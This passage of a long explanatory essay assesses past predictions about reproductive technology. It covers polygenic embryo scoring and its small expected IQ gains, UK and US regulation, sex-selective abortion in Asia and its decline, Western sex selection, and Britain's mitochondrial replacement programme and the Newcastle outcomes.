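The formula assumes that R measures how well the score predicts differences between siblings. Published accuracy figures often come from unrelated people, whose scores partly reflect ancestry or the home their parents provide, which siblings share. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 study, adds that scores for height and IQ work considerably worse in people without European ancestry. Parents who select on several traits at once gain less on each. Selecting for one trait can also select for others, since variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with anorexia and autism.

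The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but many transfers fail. Klausner and colleagues showed that earlier estimates of reductions in disease risk were too high for this reason, and their argument applies equally to IQ. Suppose each of the five embryos in the worked example has a 40 per cent chance of being born if transferred, the rate they use in one illustration. If the couple transfers the embryos in order of score, highest first, until one succeeds, the average gain falls from 2.8 points to about 1.2.

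Newer scores are better, but how much better is disputed. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score for cognitive ability within two groups of siblings and reported direct, reliable and portable genetic effects. That weakens the objection that such scores only detect family background. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical article in the newsletter The Infinitesimal, estimated that an ideal score of the current type would yield a gain of at most about 6 IQ points with ten embryos.

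Nucleus Genomics, a US company, projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest embryo, the gain over an average one is about 7 points. To produce that gain, the score would have to explain about 19 per cent of the variance in IQ. Customers may well read the larger number as the benefit they are buying, but the expected gain over choosing an embryo at random would be the smaller one.

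Models have predicted that, under ideal conditions, choosing the lowest-risk embryo could cut the risk of schizophrenia or Crohn's disease by up to half. For an illness that affects one person in a hundred, halving the risk means lowering it from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so 200 couples would have to select embryos to prevent one case. No company can check such a prediction soon, because most of these diseases appear decades after birth.

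*A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* examined breast cancer scores in embryos from couples already having PGT. Choosing by score instead of by the usual quality grading typically changed the selected embryo's ranking by only 10 to 12 points, and the study did not support routine use.

### What is for sale, and who buys it

In late 2026 at least four American companies, Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus, score embryos. Between them, they cover diseases including diabetes, coronary artery disease, several cancers and schizophrenia. Nucleus says in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* that it also predicts height, body mass index, hair colour, eye colour and intelligence, and screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Its advertisements on the New York subway urged people to "Have your best baby".

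The companies built their product on existing tests. Many American IVF patients already pay for PGT-A, which checks whether an embryo has the right number of chromosomes, and current versions often sequence DNA from across the genome. Herasight has developed a method that calculates polygenic scores from ordinary PGT-A data and the parents' genomes, so the clinic doesn't need to work with a specialised laboratory. A couple who have paid for PGT-A can add a forecast of their child's height without another procedure, as in Volokh's cost mechanism.

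Attitudes may have changed too. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, who has an obvious interest in claiming this, said the company expected outrage when it went public in 2025, but "Culture had moved on" (Soufi, *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*).

Professional bodies still oppose the clinical use of polygenic embryo testing. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in the winter of 2025–26 that it "should not be used clinically at this time" and belongs only in supervised research. The International Society of Psychiatric Genetics also recommends against clinical use. But the American society's statement is guidance, and no US federal law requires clinics to follow it.

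Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* argues that embryo selection is obviously worth the price for well-off parents who are already having IVF, if one company's figures are right. The argument depends mostly on that condition. The company said that most customers gain one to four years of healthy life, and in the blog's test of its tool on a set of twenty embryos, the healthiest gained 1.66 years. Few patients have twenty embryos, and those with the fewest are often the ones who need IVF most. Porneso thinks ranking needs at least five embryos to work well and therefore suits infertile couples badly.

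There is no reliable public count of how many people buy scores. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* states that fertility clinics do not offer them as standard care. IVF accounts for about 2 per cent of American births, so even if every IVF patient bought a score, about 98 per cent of children would be born without one. That share would fall if fertile couples began using IVF to select embryos. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, expects use to grow because parents want desirable traits.

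### Scoring British embryos in America

British law bars clinics from offering polygenic testing. They may test embryos for a serious condition only where there is a particular risk of it, usually because a parent or relative carries a known mutation. Thompson's *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* also argues that the scores are unproven and that rejecting embryos because of them would lower a couple's chance of having a baby.

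The ban doesn't depend on that second argument, because Parliament permits embryo testing only for certain purposes, whatever the evidence. Polygenic scores would still be illegal if they became accurate. Clinics may sell PGT-A even though the HFEA gives it a red rating, the worst it has, for improving the chance of having a baby. The share of patients using PGT-A nearly doubled from 7 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024.

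Some patients have found a way around this restriction. Devlin (2025), in *IVF couples in Britain use legal loophole to get IQ predictions*, reported that couples were sending their embryos' raw genetic data to companies abroad. Cristina Hickman, an embryologist who founded the Avenues clinic in London, had alerted the HFEA to the practice. In Progress Educational Trust's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*, the clinic's founder describes two patients who used data protection law to get the data from the laboratory that had done their PGT-A.

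Hickman and Thompson disagree about whether the laboratory had to hand over the data. Hickman holds that refusing would have been illegal. Thompson argues that data which cannot lawfully guide treatment in the UK is not the patient's personal data, so the patient has no automatic right to it. Progress Educational Trust's *PGT-P in the UK*, a reply to Thompson, points out that neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has settled the question.

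Nothing stops a couple from having their data scored overseas, but a British clinic may not use the result to choose an embryo. Baroness Merron, a health minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that testing embryos this way was unlawful (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2025). An HFEA licence condition also forbids clinics to transfer any embryo that has been through a genetic test the HFEA has not authorised. Chain told a meeting that "There is no legal loophole" (Progress Educational Trust, *Polygenic Risk, Polygenic Scores, Polygenic Indices*).

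She may be right about the law, but it is hard to enforce, because only clinicians can knowingly break it and patients can keep the scores from them. Clinics' consent forms routinely ask patients whether they prefer a particular embryo, and patients don't have to explain their choice. A couple who know that embryo three has the highest score can ask for embryo three. Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* reports that Hickman doubts a judge would force the couple to accept a different one.

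She supports legalising the scores for health but not for intelligence or looks. Her best argument is that the current rules are inconsistent. A parent may screen embryos for a BRCA mutation but not for a high risk of type 1 diabetes, though both tests yield probabilities and type 1 diabetes is a serious, lifelong illness. Chain replies that polygenic testing assesses the likelihood of a condition instead of searching for its presence. But a BRCA test also assesses likelihood, since it finds a mutation that makes cancer likely, not cancer itself. The real differences are that one identifiable mutation causes most of the extra risk in BRCA cases, and that this risk is much larger than most polygenic scores can show. The second difference is a matter of degree, so it shrinks as scores improve and is smaller in families with several affected relatives.

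### Disability and parents' freedom

The disability critique would apply even if every score were perfectly accurate. Adrienne Asch, an American bioethicist who was blind, objected in the 1990s to using prenatal tests to select against disability. She argued that people who reject a future child over one characteristic reduce the child to that characteristic, and signal to those who live with it that they should not have been born. She also feared that society might do less for disabled people once it saw their births as avoidable.

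Prenatal testing gives the best evidence on the second fear, since it reaches far more pregnancies than embryo testing. Denmark began offering screening for Down syndrome to all pregnant women in 2004, and births of children with the condition roughly halved. In the US, however, support for disabled people grew while prenatal testing spread. Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990, and the life expectancy of people with Down syndrome has more than doubled since the early 1980s. Cyprus nearly ended births with severe thalassaemia through screening, and having fewer new patients helped the state afford treatment for existing ones.

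Testing may still have done damage. Support might have grown faster without it, and a small community can lose specialist doctors and political weight even while the law improves for disabled people in general. But the evidence counts against a simple forecast that fewer births will mean less help. It doesn't resolve Asch's first objection, which is about what the choice expresses.

Defenders of reproductive freedom reply that choosing an embryo is among the most personal decisions people make, and that a state must show harm to someone before forbidding it. The selected child is not obviously harmed, because without the selection a different child would have been born. Parents can also want to avoid a disease without thinking less of people who have it, much as a pregnant woman takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida. These arguments make a strong case for letting parents avoid serious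 illness, but they don't justify misleading advertisements, which limit the freedom to make an informed choice.

*There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'* (Ball, 2026) describes a newer worry from a commentary in Nature Human Behaviour. Marketing can turn an option into a duty, so that parents who decline look negligent, and a child who falls short of a forecast may disappoint their parents. The commentary argues that this pressure will arise whether or not the scores work.

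The British system is stricter than the American one but harder to reconcile with Asch's objection. A public body approves conditions one at a time, and so has had to name more than 1,900 as serious enough to justify rejecting an embryo. American law names none and leaves the judgement to parents, whom companies can influence. Someone more worried about what the state says of disabled people than about commercial pressure might therefore prefer the American system.

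### How far the prediction came true

The critics of 1990 were right about availability in the United States, where couples can now buy embryo rankings for height and intelligence, a little over thirty years after the first test for a fatal disease. Testing for fatal diseases also clearly helped to bring about these rankings, since scoring embryos depends on the biopsies and laboratory methods that doctors developed for families affected by disease. In Britain a rule has blocked such rankings, although a few determined patients have found a way around it. British practice did widen to include tissue matching and BRCA testing, but Parliament limited testing to medical purposes.

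Supporters have been closer to the truth about uptake so far, as there is no sign of the mass use that Silver feared. That could reflect a lack of interest or simply the burden of IVF treatment. If the burden is the main reason, making IVF easier could lead to wider use.

The prediction is weakest in its claim that embryo selection would create a genetic upper class. Parents who pay to select the highest-scoring of five embryos can expect a gain of a few IQ points at best, and perhaps only one once failed transfers are counted. Gains of that size in a small fraction of births cannot create such a class. They are small largely because eggs are scarce. If doctors could one day grow eggs from a patient's skin cells, a couple might have a hundred viable embryos, and selecting with a score that explained 20 per cent of the variance in IQ would then give an average gain of about 12 points.

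## Sex selection in Asia and the West

More parents have chosen a child's sex than any other trait. Governments also record the sex of every registered birth, so critics' predictions about sex selection are easier to check than most.

The best-known prediction came from Amitai Etzioni, an American sociologist who wrote about "sex control" in *Science* in 1968. He thought American parents would choose more boys, and Reason's *Sexing Babies* (2004) quotes his prediction that sex control would "cause a severe imbalance of the sexes". *Sex Preselection Not Yet Practical*, a 1975 review by Rinehart, summarised the effects Etzioni expected from a shift to about 121 boys per 100 girls. Men would marry later or not at all, crime and prostitution would increase, cultural activity would decline, and more men would be homosexual, which few people would now consider a harm.

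Others had similar fears. A month before Etzioni's article, Science News reported Edwards and Gardner's work on rabbit embryos and warned of "imbalances, even fads" if parents could choose the sex of their children. The British microbiologist John Postgate speculated in 1973 that women might lose the freedom to work or to travel alone. He favoured the technology anyway, because fewer girls would mean fewer mothers and slower population growth.

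Later warnings focused on fertility clinics. *Ethical Aspects of Sex Control* (2003), a staff paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, discussed embryo testing and sperm sorting, which separates sperm that produce girls from those that produce boys. It called choosing a child's sex "a short step" from choosing eye colour, height or IQ, and predicted that distorted sex ratios would persist and spread.

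### The technique that mattered

In 1975 selective abortion was the only reliable way to choose a child's sex, but Rinehart thought it unlikely to become popular. Amniocentesis, which collects fetal cells from the surrounding fluid, was not safe before 16 weeks, and abortion after that was expensive and somewhat risky. In one survey, only 5 per cent of US doctors said they would perform the test to help parents choose.

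In the 1970s the Indian government barred sex tests from its hospitals after learning that 300 women who had asked for amniocentesis all intended to abort the fetus if it was female. Private clinics took over, and by 1987, 258 of them in Bombay offered the test. Some advertised that it was better to spend 500 rupees now than 50,000 later, referring to the cost of a daughter's dowry. Doctors had introduced the test to find disease, and its use to avoid having girls is the kind of slide that critics of reproductive technology describe.

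Ultrasound then made sex selection much cheaper. The Economist's *The stunning decline of the preference for having boys* (2025) says sex-selective abortion became widespread in the late 1980s, when cheap ultrasound machines became available to parents who wanted a son but not a large family. China's one-child policy, introduced in 1979, often prevented parents from having a large family. Nearly every Chinese township clinic had an ultrasound machine, and abortions were free, according to Bumgarner (2007). According to The New Atlantis' *The Global War Against Baby Girls*, large populations almost always had between 103 and 106 newborn boys per 100 girls before the 1980s.

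IVF played almost no part in Asia's skewed sex ratios. South Korea's sex ratio at birth reached nearly 116 boys per 100 girls in 1990, the year the Hammersmith team's first patients gave birth after embryo testing.

### Counting the missing girls

A sex ratio can be converted into a share of girls not born. Suppose a country has 116 boys for every 100 girls. At the natural ratio of 105 boys per 100 girls, there would be about 110.5 girls for every 116 boys (116 / 1.05). About 10.5 girls are missing, or 9.5 per cent of the number expected.

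The table applies the same calculation to figures from The Economist, in an article that BusinessDay reprinted.

| Country | High point | Expected girls not born | Latest ratio | Expected girls not born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 115.7 (1990) | 9.2% | about 105 | about 0% |
| China | 117.8 (2006) | 10.9% | 109.8 (2024) | 4.4% |
| India | 109.6 (2010) | 4.2% | 106.8 | 1.7% |

Other sources give higher figures for the past. Reason put China at just under 120 and India at 113 in 2004. Some Chinese parents hid daughters from officials, which inflated the recorded ratio. India has to estimate its ratio from surveys and incomplete registers.

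The economist Amartya Sen drew the world's attention to the problem in 1990, when he estimated that more than 100 million women were missing, mostly in Asia. Women's Agenda's *Is there a new global trend towards having girls over boys?* attributes his figure to infanticide, but Sen's main explanation was that families gave girls and women less food and medical care. He compared the numbers of living men and women of all ages, and most of the women he counted as missing had been born. The demographer Ansley Coale used a different baseline and estimated about 60 million. The figure of 160 million in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Consequence of Unnatural Selection* (2011) also covers women as well as girls, so none of these totals measures sex-selective abortion.

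Demographers now model births separately. *Maternal Folic Acid and Dietary Folate Intake in Relation to Sex Ratio* cites a study of 202 countries that found 12 with clearly distorted sex ratios at birth and a total of 23.1 million missing female births between 1970 and 2017. *Is sex ratio at birth an appropriate measure of prenatal sex selection?*, published in 2018, gives a total of more than 30 million. Much of the disagreement comes from the natural sex ratio each estimate assumes, since a difference of one point adds up to millions of births over several decades.

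The number of girls missing at birth each year has fallen steeply. The Economist estimated that 1.6 million were missing in 2000 and about 200,000 in 2025. The second figure is probably low, since China had about 9.5 million births in 2024 and its figures alone imply roughly 200,000 missing girls, at a natural ratio of 105 boys per 100 girls. But the decline is hard to dispute, and it has been faster than some demographers expected. *Probabilistic projection of the sex ratio at birth and missing female births* forecast in 2020 that an average of 469,000 girls a year would be missing at birth in India between 2017 and 2025. India's latest ratio implies fewer than half as many.

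### Why South Korea's ratio returned to normal

South Korea was the first country to reverse a large rise in the ratio of boys to girls at birth. At the peak, parents had more than 200 boys for every 100 girls among third children, and close to 250 among fourth children, according to the online digest *The world this wiki*. Most families left the sex of a first child to chance and intervened only if they still had no son.

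In 1987, South Korea banned doctors from telling parents the sex of a fetus. The sex ratio at birth kept rising for three years and was still about 115 boys per 100 girls in 1994, when parliament increased the penalties. The ratio then fell, so tougher enforcement may have helped. But the ban cannot explain why the ratio is normal today. The Constitutional Court ruled against the complete ban in 2008, and parliament then let doctors tell parents after 32 weeks. In 2024 the court struck down the remaining restriction, and parents did not go back to selecting boys.

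A change in family law that gave daughters an equal right to inherit took effect in 1991, early enough to have contributed. The better-known reform abolished the system under which a man normally headed each family and a son succeeded him, but it took effect only in 2008, when the ratio was already nearly normal. The national pension scheme began in 1988 but did not cover most of the self-employed until 1999. Few old people could have lived on it in the 1990s, although younger parents may have expected to depend less on a son.

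Woojin Chung and Monica Das Gupta used surveys from 1991 and 2003 to examine the decline in son preference. They attributed about a quarter of the decline to the growing share of women who were educated or lived in cities, and the rest to a change in attitudes across all groups, including rural women with little schooling. According to *The world this wiki*, the share of women who thought it necessary to have a son fell from 48 per cent in 1985 to 6 per cent in 2003.

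Son preference was therefore already weakening when the sex ratio was at its worst. Ultrasound had spread so quickly that a shrinking group of determined parents could have a larger effect than before. This suggests that weaker demand was the main reason for the recovery, and that the ban at most made it happen sooner. Extrapolating from South Korea's births in 1990 would have wrongly predicted that the imbalance would get worse.

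### The bans in India and China

India passed a national law on prenatal testing in 1994, and it took effect in 1996. It allows testing for specified medical reasons, forbids doctors to reveal the sex of a fetus and requires clinics to register. Even so, between the 1991 and 2001 censuses, the number of boys per 100 girls among children under seven rose from about 114 to 126 in Punjab and from 114 to 122 in Haryana. The Supreme Court then ordered governments to enforce the law, and in 2003 parliament extended it to methods used before conception.

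The Act is hard to enforce because the doctor and the parents both want to keep the crime secret. A scan takes minutes and has legitimate uses, and a doctor can reveal the sex with a gesture. Courts have convicted few people compared with the number of missing girls.

The ratio might have risen further without the Act, so its rise does not prove that the Act had no effect. *Is sex ratio at birth an appropriate measure of prenatal sex selection?* describes researchers as divided over whether the Act had an effect. The economists Arindam Nandi and Anil Deolalikar compared places first covered by a ban in 1996 with Maharashtra, which had passed its own in 1988. They concluded that the national law had prevented a further fall in the proportion of girls. Their result depends on the two groups having otherwise followed similar trends, but it is better evidence than the national trend alone.

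Within India, Punjab's ratio rose by 12 points while Kerala's stayed at about 104, although both states were under the same Act and had access to the same machines. At the conference that Reason reported on, an Indian physician said that ratios were also close to natural among Muslims and Christians, and in families where the women could read.

Son preference has weakened in India but not disappeared. The Tribune's *Global shift towards girls increasing, in India son preference persists* still lists Haryana, Punjab and Uttar Pradesh as areas of concern. In *The last child's gender still tells the truth*, Deka and Das (2025) looked at the youngest child in each family and found 133 boys per 100 girls where parents stopped at one child and 151 where they stopped at three. Parents can produce this pattern without any technology by having children until they get a son. Stopping after a son barely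 affects the national sex ratio, because each pregnancy still has the natural chance of being a boy, but it means girls grow up in larger families on average and share their parents' money with more siblings.

China also banned sex tests without a medical reason, but for decades its limits on family size gave parents a strong motive to break the ban. The government later acted against illegal scans while also paying families with daughters and campaigning against patriarchal traditions. The sex ratio at birth began to fall after 2006, about a decade before the one-child policy ended, so ending the policy cannot have started the decline. About 100,000 Chinese women a year still abort a female fetus because of its sex, according to *The world this wiki*.

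### Did a surplus of men cause the predicted harm?

Etzioni wrote about the US, but we can check his list of social effects against evidence from China. Men there outnumbered women by more than 42 million in 2015, according to Science News. The economist Lena Edlund and her colleagues compared Chinese provinces over time and found more crime where the surplus of young men was larger. They estimated that the surplus accounted for about one-seventh of the rise in crime since the mid-1990s. That supports Etzioni, although most of the rise had other causes.

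A surplus of men also leaves more of them without children. Every child has one mother and one father, so when men outnumber women, the average man must have fewer children than the average woman. *Masculinization of populations reverses sex differences in fertility*, a 2026 study, separates the part of such surpluses due to births from the part due to differences in death rates.

The most dramatic forecast failed. In *Bare Branches*, the political scientists Valerie Hudson and Andrea den Boer argued that China's 30 million surplus men would threaten world peace by 2020. China did have that surplus, but it has not fought a major war, and nobody has shown that the sex ratio shaped its foreign policy.

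### American clinics and a stable sex ratio

The American sex ratio fell slightly between 1971 and 2002, although Etzioni had forecast a rise. In 2001 it was 104.6, tied for the lowest figure since 1940.

*Bioethical Considerations of Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis for Sex Selection* found no US law on using embryo testing to choose a child's sex. Some states, however, forbid sex-selective abortion, a discrepancy that Kanowsky (2022) criticises.

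Professional guidance was the main restraint, and it loosened in stages. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine discouraged embryo testing for sex alone in 1994 and 1999. In May 2001 it accepted sperm sorting, once shown to be safe and effective, for parents who wanted a child of the sex they did not already have. A fertility company then asked why it could not offer embryo testing, which was more accurate, for the same purpose. The company was using one permission to argue for the next, much as Volokh's account of precedent would predict. The chair of the society's ethics committee approved in a written reply. After public criticism, the society went back to discouraging such testing, as the staff paper for the President's Council on Bioethics recounts, but since 2015 it has left the decision to individual clinics.

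Sex selection is now widely available. Capelouto and colleagues reported in 2018 that 73 per cent of the fertility clinics they surveyed offered it, and that most of those did not limit it to parents who already had a child of the other sex. There is no good recent count of how many patients use it, but it accounted for about 9 per cent of embryo-testing cycles in the 2006 survey of American clinics.

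Even if every American IVF baby, about one birth in fifty, were a boy, the national ratio would rise only from 105 to about 109 boys per 100 girls, still far short of the 121 in Etzioni's scenario.

American customers have not consistently wanted boys. Of more than 3,000 sperm-sorting cycles at MicroSort, a service run by a clinic in Virginia, 77 per cent were for girls, according to Reason. That figure overstates the preference for girls among parents in general, because MicroSort worked better for parents who wanted a daughter. Its samples were 91 per cent pure for girls and only 75 per cent for boys. Most customers wanted to "balance" a family in which all the children were of one sex. An earlier study of 178 couples at a New York clinic found that the 120 American couples chose whichever sex was missing among their children, while all 58 couples from abroad asked for a boy.

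Israel's system is much stricter. A national committee considers each request to choose an embryo's sex, and normally expects the couple to have four children of one sex and none of the other. Most applicants still wanted boys. The committee received 411 applications in its first seven years, completed about half of them and approved a fifth of those, according to *The Israeli National Committee for sex selection by pre-implantation genetic diagnosis*.

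Many Western parents do not want to choose their baby's sex. In a German survey, 92 per cent said they would not take a hypothetical free pill that determined it. Americans were more interested, and 18 per cent could imagine using a service like MicroSort. Americans who preferred a boy for their first child outnumbered those who preferred a girl by two to one. If nearly everyone chose, that preference could leave more girls growing up as younger sisters even if the overall sex ratio stayed balanced.

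### The British ban

Britain forbids clinics to select an embryo by sex unless the child would be at risk of a serious condition that affects one sex more than the other. From 1993 the HFEA applied this policy through its licensing rules, and Parliament wrote it into law in 2008. The ban also covers sperm sorting.

Alan and Louise Masterton tested the policy in 2000. They had four sons, and their only daughter had died in an accident the year before. They wanted to use embryo testing to have another girl, but could not get permission and went to a clinic in Italy. Treatment there produced a single male embryo, which they donated to another couple. Helping them seems unlikely to have harmed women or upset the sex ratio. But a regulator that made an exception for them would have had to judge other families' reasons too, as Israel's committee does.

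The law on abortion is less specific. *Engendering Harm* discusses a 2015 proposal to make sex-selective abortion a separate crime, which Parliament rejected. The ban on selecting embryos by sex has held, but few British parents could have done this even without the ban.

### Selection within immigrant communities

Some sex selection in Western countries does not show up in national averages. PRB's *Sex Ratio at Birth Deteriorating Among Asian Immigrants in the United States* (2008) reports on a study of American census data for Chinese, Korean and Indian families. If the first child was a girl, the ratio for the second child was 117 boys per 100 girls. If the first two were girls, the ratio for the third child was 151 boys per 100 girls. By the earlier calculation, about 10 per cent of expected girls were missing among these second children and about 30 per cent among the third.

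In England and Wales, the sex ratio among babies of Indian-born mothers rose from 103 boys per 100 girls in the 1970s to 114.4 by 2005, according to PRB. *Sex ratios at birth in Australia according to mother's country of birth* examined all 5.6 million births recorded there between 1997 and 2016. It found an excess of boys among the children of Chinese-born and Indian-born women, mainly in later births. Because the Australian data cover virtually every birth, a biased sample cannot explain the result.

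These families lived under the same laws as their neighbours and used the same health services, but they were more likely to want a son. Sex selection was mostly limited to parents who already had daughters, so even in these communities most people did not do it. The preference for sons may weaken in later generations, as it did in South Korea.

Newer blood tests can reveal a fetus's sex from about ten weeks, much earlier than amniocentesis could, and many Western women now take them. *Sex selection and non-invasive prenatal testing* notes that parents in countries without a strong preference for sons usually justify sex selection as family balancing. Most parents in these countries learn the sex and continue the pregnancy either way.

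### Scoring the forecasts

Etzioni's specific forecast of a sex imbalance in the US was wrong. American parents could legally pay for sex selection, but most did not want it enough to go through artificial insemination or IVF, and those who did wanted girls as well as boys. Britain's ban therefore probably stopped some parents from choosing their child's sex, but Britain probably would not have had a national shortage of girls without it.

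In Asia, the broader warning about a surplus of men came true, with tens of millions of girls missing. Etzioni deserves some credit for seeing that private choices could add up to a public harm, but he was wrong about which parents would make them. Rinehart knew that the preference for sons was strongest in developing countries, but did not foresee that a cheap scan would make selective abortion practical there.

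The prediction that choosing sex would lead to choosing other traits has been more accurate in the US. Parents who buy polygenic scores now use the same clinics and embryo biopsies as parents who choose their child's sex, and a customer who has paid to choose a girl may find it less strange to choose for height. But there is little evidence for that change in attitude, and clinics would have offered the same biopsies to test for disease even without sex selection.

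The same ultrasound scan had little effect on the sex ratio at birth in Kerala and a large one in Punjab, so a forecast based on what a technique can do was a poor guide. Some critics concentrated on sperm sorting and embryo testing, which were too expensive and difficult for mass use. Almost all of the shortage of girls would have occurred even if every country had banned both methods in 1980.

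## Mitochondrial replacement and the germline

Unlike choosing an embryo by sex or genetic score, mitochondrial replacement gives a child DNA from a donor as well as from two parents, and daughters can pass the donor's DNA on. Britain legalised the technique in 2015, becoming the first country to make an exception to the rule against germline changes. Critics predicted that other exceptions would follow.

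### How embryologists move the DNA

Each cell has many copies of mitochondrial DNA, and in some women only some of the copies are faulty. The proportion varies randomly from egg to egg, so a clinic can test several embryos and transfer one with few faulty copies. Testing cannot help a woman whose copies are all faulty, or whose embryos all have a high proportion of faulty copies. Mitochondrial replacement is meant for these women, who could otherwise avoid the risk of passing on mitochondrial disease only by using a donor's egg, adopting or having no children.

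In spindle transfer, done before fertilisation, the embryologist moves the mother's chromosomes together with the spindle, the structure that holds them. *Towards germline gene therapy of inherited mitochondrial diseases*, from Shoukhrat Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon, describes a test on 65 donated eggs. These eggs fertilised about as often as untreated eggs, but 52 per cent of those that fertilised had an abnormal number of pronuclei, the two packets that hold the egg's and the sperm's DNA just after fertilisation.

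In pronuclear transfer, the method used in Newcastle, the embryologist fertilises both women's eggs, then moves the pronuclei from the intended mother's egg into the donor's, whose own pronuclei have been removed. This uses up a fertilised donor egg, which matters to anyone who believes an embryo has moral status from conception.

Both methods carry over a little of the fluid around the mother's chromosomes, along with some of her mitochondria, so the embryo starts with mostly donor mitochondria and a few of the mother's. Only a daughter can pass that mixture on, through her eggs, so the National Academies in the US recommended in 2016 that the first trials there transfer only male embryos. Britain did not restrict transfers by sex.

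### The prediction and the government's definition

Darnovsky (2013) made the critics' case in *A Slippery Slope to Human Germline Modification*, published in Nature. She wrote that Britain would "unilaterally cross a legal and ethical line" that the whole international community had observed between somatic and germline changes. King (2013), *Eugenics Fear Over Gene Modification*, a Guardian letter that Darnovsky also signed, said that crossing the line was likely to lead to "designer" babies.

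This prediction has a stronger basis than most because it specifies the barrier and suggests how it would fail. A rule against all germline changes is easy to state, but after one exception the argument is about which changes to allow. The predicted endpoint is less clear, because "wider germline modification" could mean offering mitochondrial replacement to more patients, editing nuclear genes to prevent disease, or editing them to choose traits.

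The government replied with a definition of genetic modification that excluded mitochondrial replacement. In September 2014 the health minister George Freeman told Parliament that no agreed definition existed for humans, so his department had adopted one. *In Vitro Fertilisation* (Parallel Parliament, 2014) records that this definition covered only heritable changes to nuclear DNA. The government also stressed how little DNA the donor contributes, and compared the technique to a blood transfusion or a transplant.

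A transfusion is a poor comparison because its effects are not inherited. Cussins and Lowthorp (2018) collected other objections in *Germline Modification and Policymaking*, which they wrote at the Center for Genetics and Society, Darnovsky's organisation. David King called the definition "clearly political". The evolutionary biologist Ted Morrow thought the government was choosing terms that would make the technique look uncontroversial. Cussins and Lowthorp also cited evidence that mitochondrial genes affect not only energy supply but also ageing, metabolism and perhaps cognition.

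The critics were right that the technique changes the germline, as even the title of the Oregon paper indicates. But the government's definition created a replacement barrier. It is strong by Evans's standard because nuclear and mitochondrial DNA are physically separate, with no series of intermediates between them. A minister who relied on that distinction in 2014 could not easily cite the same decision as a reason to allow editing of nuclear genes.

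### How Britain made the exception

The 2008 reform of the 1990 Act gave ministers the power to propose regulations permitting techniques to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, according to the HFEA's fourth scientific review (2016). Parliament approved the exception seven years later. In between, an expert panel assessed the techniques' safety and effectiveness in 2011, 2013 and 2014, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics held an ethics inquiry in 2012, and the HFEA ran a public consultation.

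The HFEA announced in 2013 that it had found "broad support" for mitochondrial replacement. Cussins and Lowthorp dispute this, because most of the roughly 1,800 people who answered its open questionnaire opposed the technique. The HFEA replied that the answers did not represent the population because anyone could take part. It was right not to treat the questionnaire as a poll, but "broad support" was a generous summary of mixed evidence.

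The Department of Health then consulted on draft regulations from February to May 2014 and received 1,857 responses (Hansard, 2014). Four out of five responses only gave a view for or against the principle (UK government, 2014). Ministers went ahead, and MPs approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128.

Clinics could not start immediately after the vote. The HFEA reconvened its panel, which advised in 2016 that doctors should use the technique only where embryo testing was unlikely to work. The HFEA accepted this advice that December, licensed the Newcastle Fertility Centre in 2017 and approved the first patients in 2018. Each patient still needs individual approval.

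By the time of the 2025 results, the HFEA had approved all 32 applications it had decided. Most of the selection happened earlier, so the approval rate alone does not show that its review was lax. The clinic had received 196 referrals, and many of the women had withdrawn, become pregnant naturally, been unfit for IVF or chosen embryo testing.

### The Newcastle results

The Newcastle team published its first detailed results in July 2025. The table follows the women who had approval, using the figures in BioNews.

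| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| HFEA approved treatment | 32 |
| Doctors collected eggs | 25 |
| Embryologists injected eggs with sperm | 22 |
| Eggs fertilised and pronuclear transfer went ahead | 19 |
| Clinic transferred or froze embryos | 18 |
| Pregnancy confirmed | 8 |
| Gave birth by the time of the report | 7 |

The seven mothers had eight children, four girls and four boys, including identical twins. An eighth woman was still pregnant. Hyslop, Aushev and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and Preimplantation Genetic Testing for mtDNA Disease*, report a pregnancy rate of 36 per cent, or 8 of the 22 women whose eggs the clinic tried to fertilise. Of the 32 women with approval, 22 per cent had given birth, though some of the others may still do so. Embryo testing led to pregnancies in 16 of 39 women, or 41 per cent, but those patients had a milder form of the problem, so the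 two pregnancy rates cannot be fairly compared.

Five of the eight newborns had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA from their mothers. In the other three, it made up 5, 12 and 16 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in the blood, and slightly more in the urine. Symptoms usually appear only at about 80 per cent. The child with 5 per cent had none detectable in the blood at 18 months. In six of the newborns, the level was at least 95 per cent lower than in the mother's own fertilised egg, and in the other two, 77 to 88 per cent lower.

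Those two results worried several specialists. The transfer probably carried over too little of the mother's mitochondrial DNA to explain them, which suggests that her mitochondria multiplied faster than the donor's as the embryo grew, a process researchers call reversal. Dagan Wells, a geneticist at Oxford, estimated in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to two papers on the use of mitochondrial donation* that reversal may affect up to a third of embryos made this way. David Clancy of Lancaster University expected a child to be born eventually with enough faulty mitochondrial DNA to cause disease.

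Blood levels may also be a poor guide to levels in other organs. Joanna Poulton, a mitochondrial geneticist at Oxford, described a woman with the same mutation as the child whose level was 16 per cent. The woman's blood level was only 11 per cent, but she had symptoms because the level in her muscle was 81 per cent. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, accept that they could sample only easily accessible tissues.

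All eight children were healthy at birth and developing normally, but three later had medical problems. One had brief muscle jerks that stopped without treatment, and another had a urinary infection. The third had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, which doctors treated successfully. The team thinks the technique did not cause these problems, arguing in part that a harmful technique would probably affect the children in similar ways. Bert Smeets, a specialist in mitochondrial genetics, disagreed with that argument because both donors and transfers differ. Eight children are too few to settle the question.

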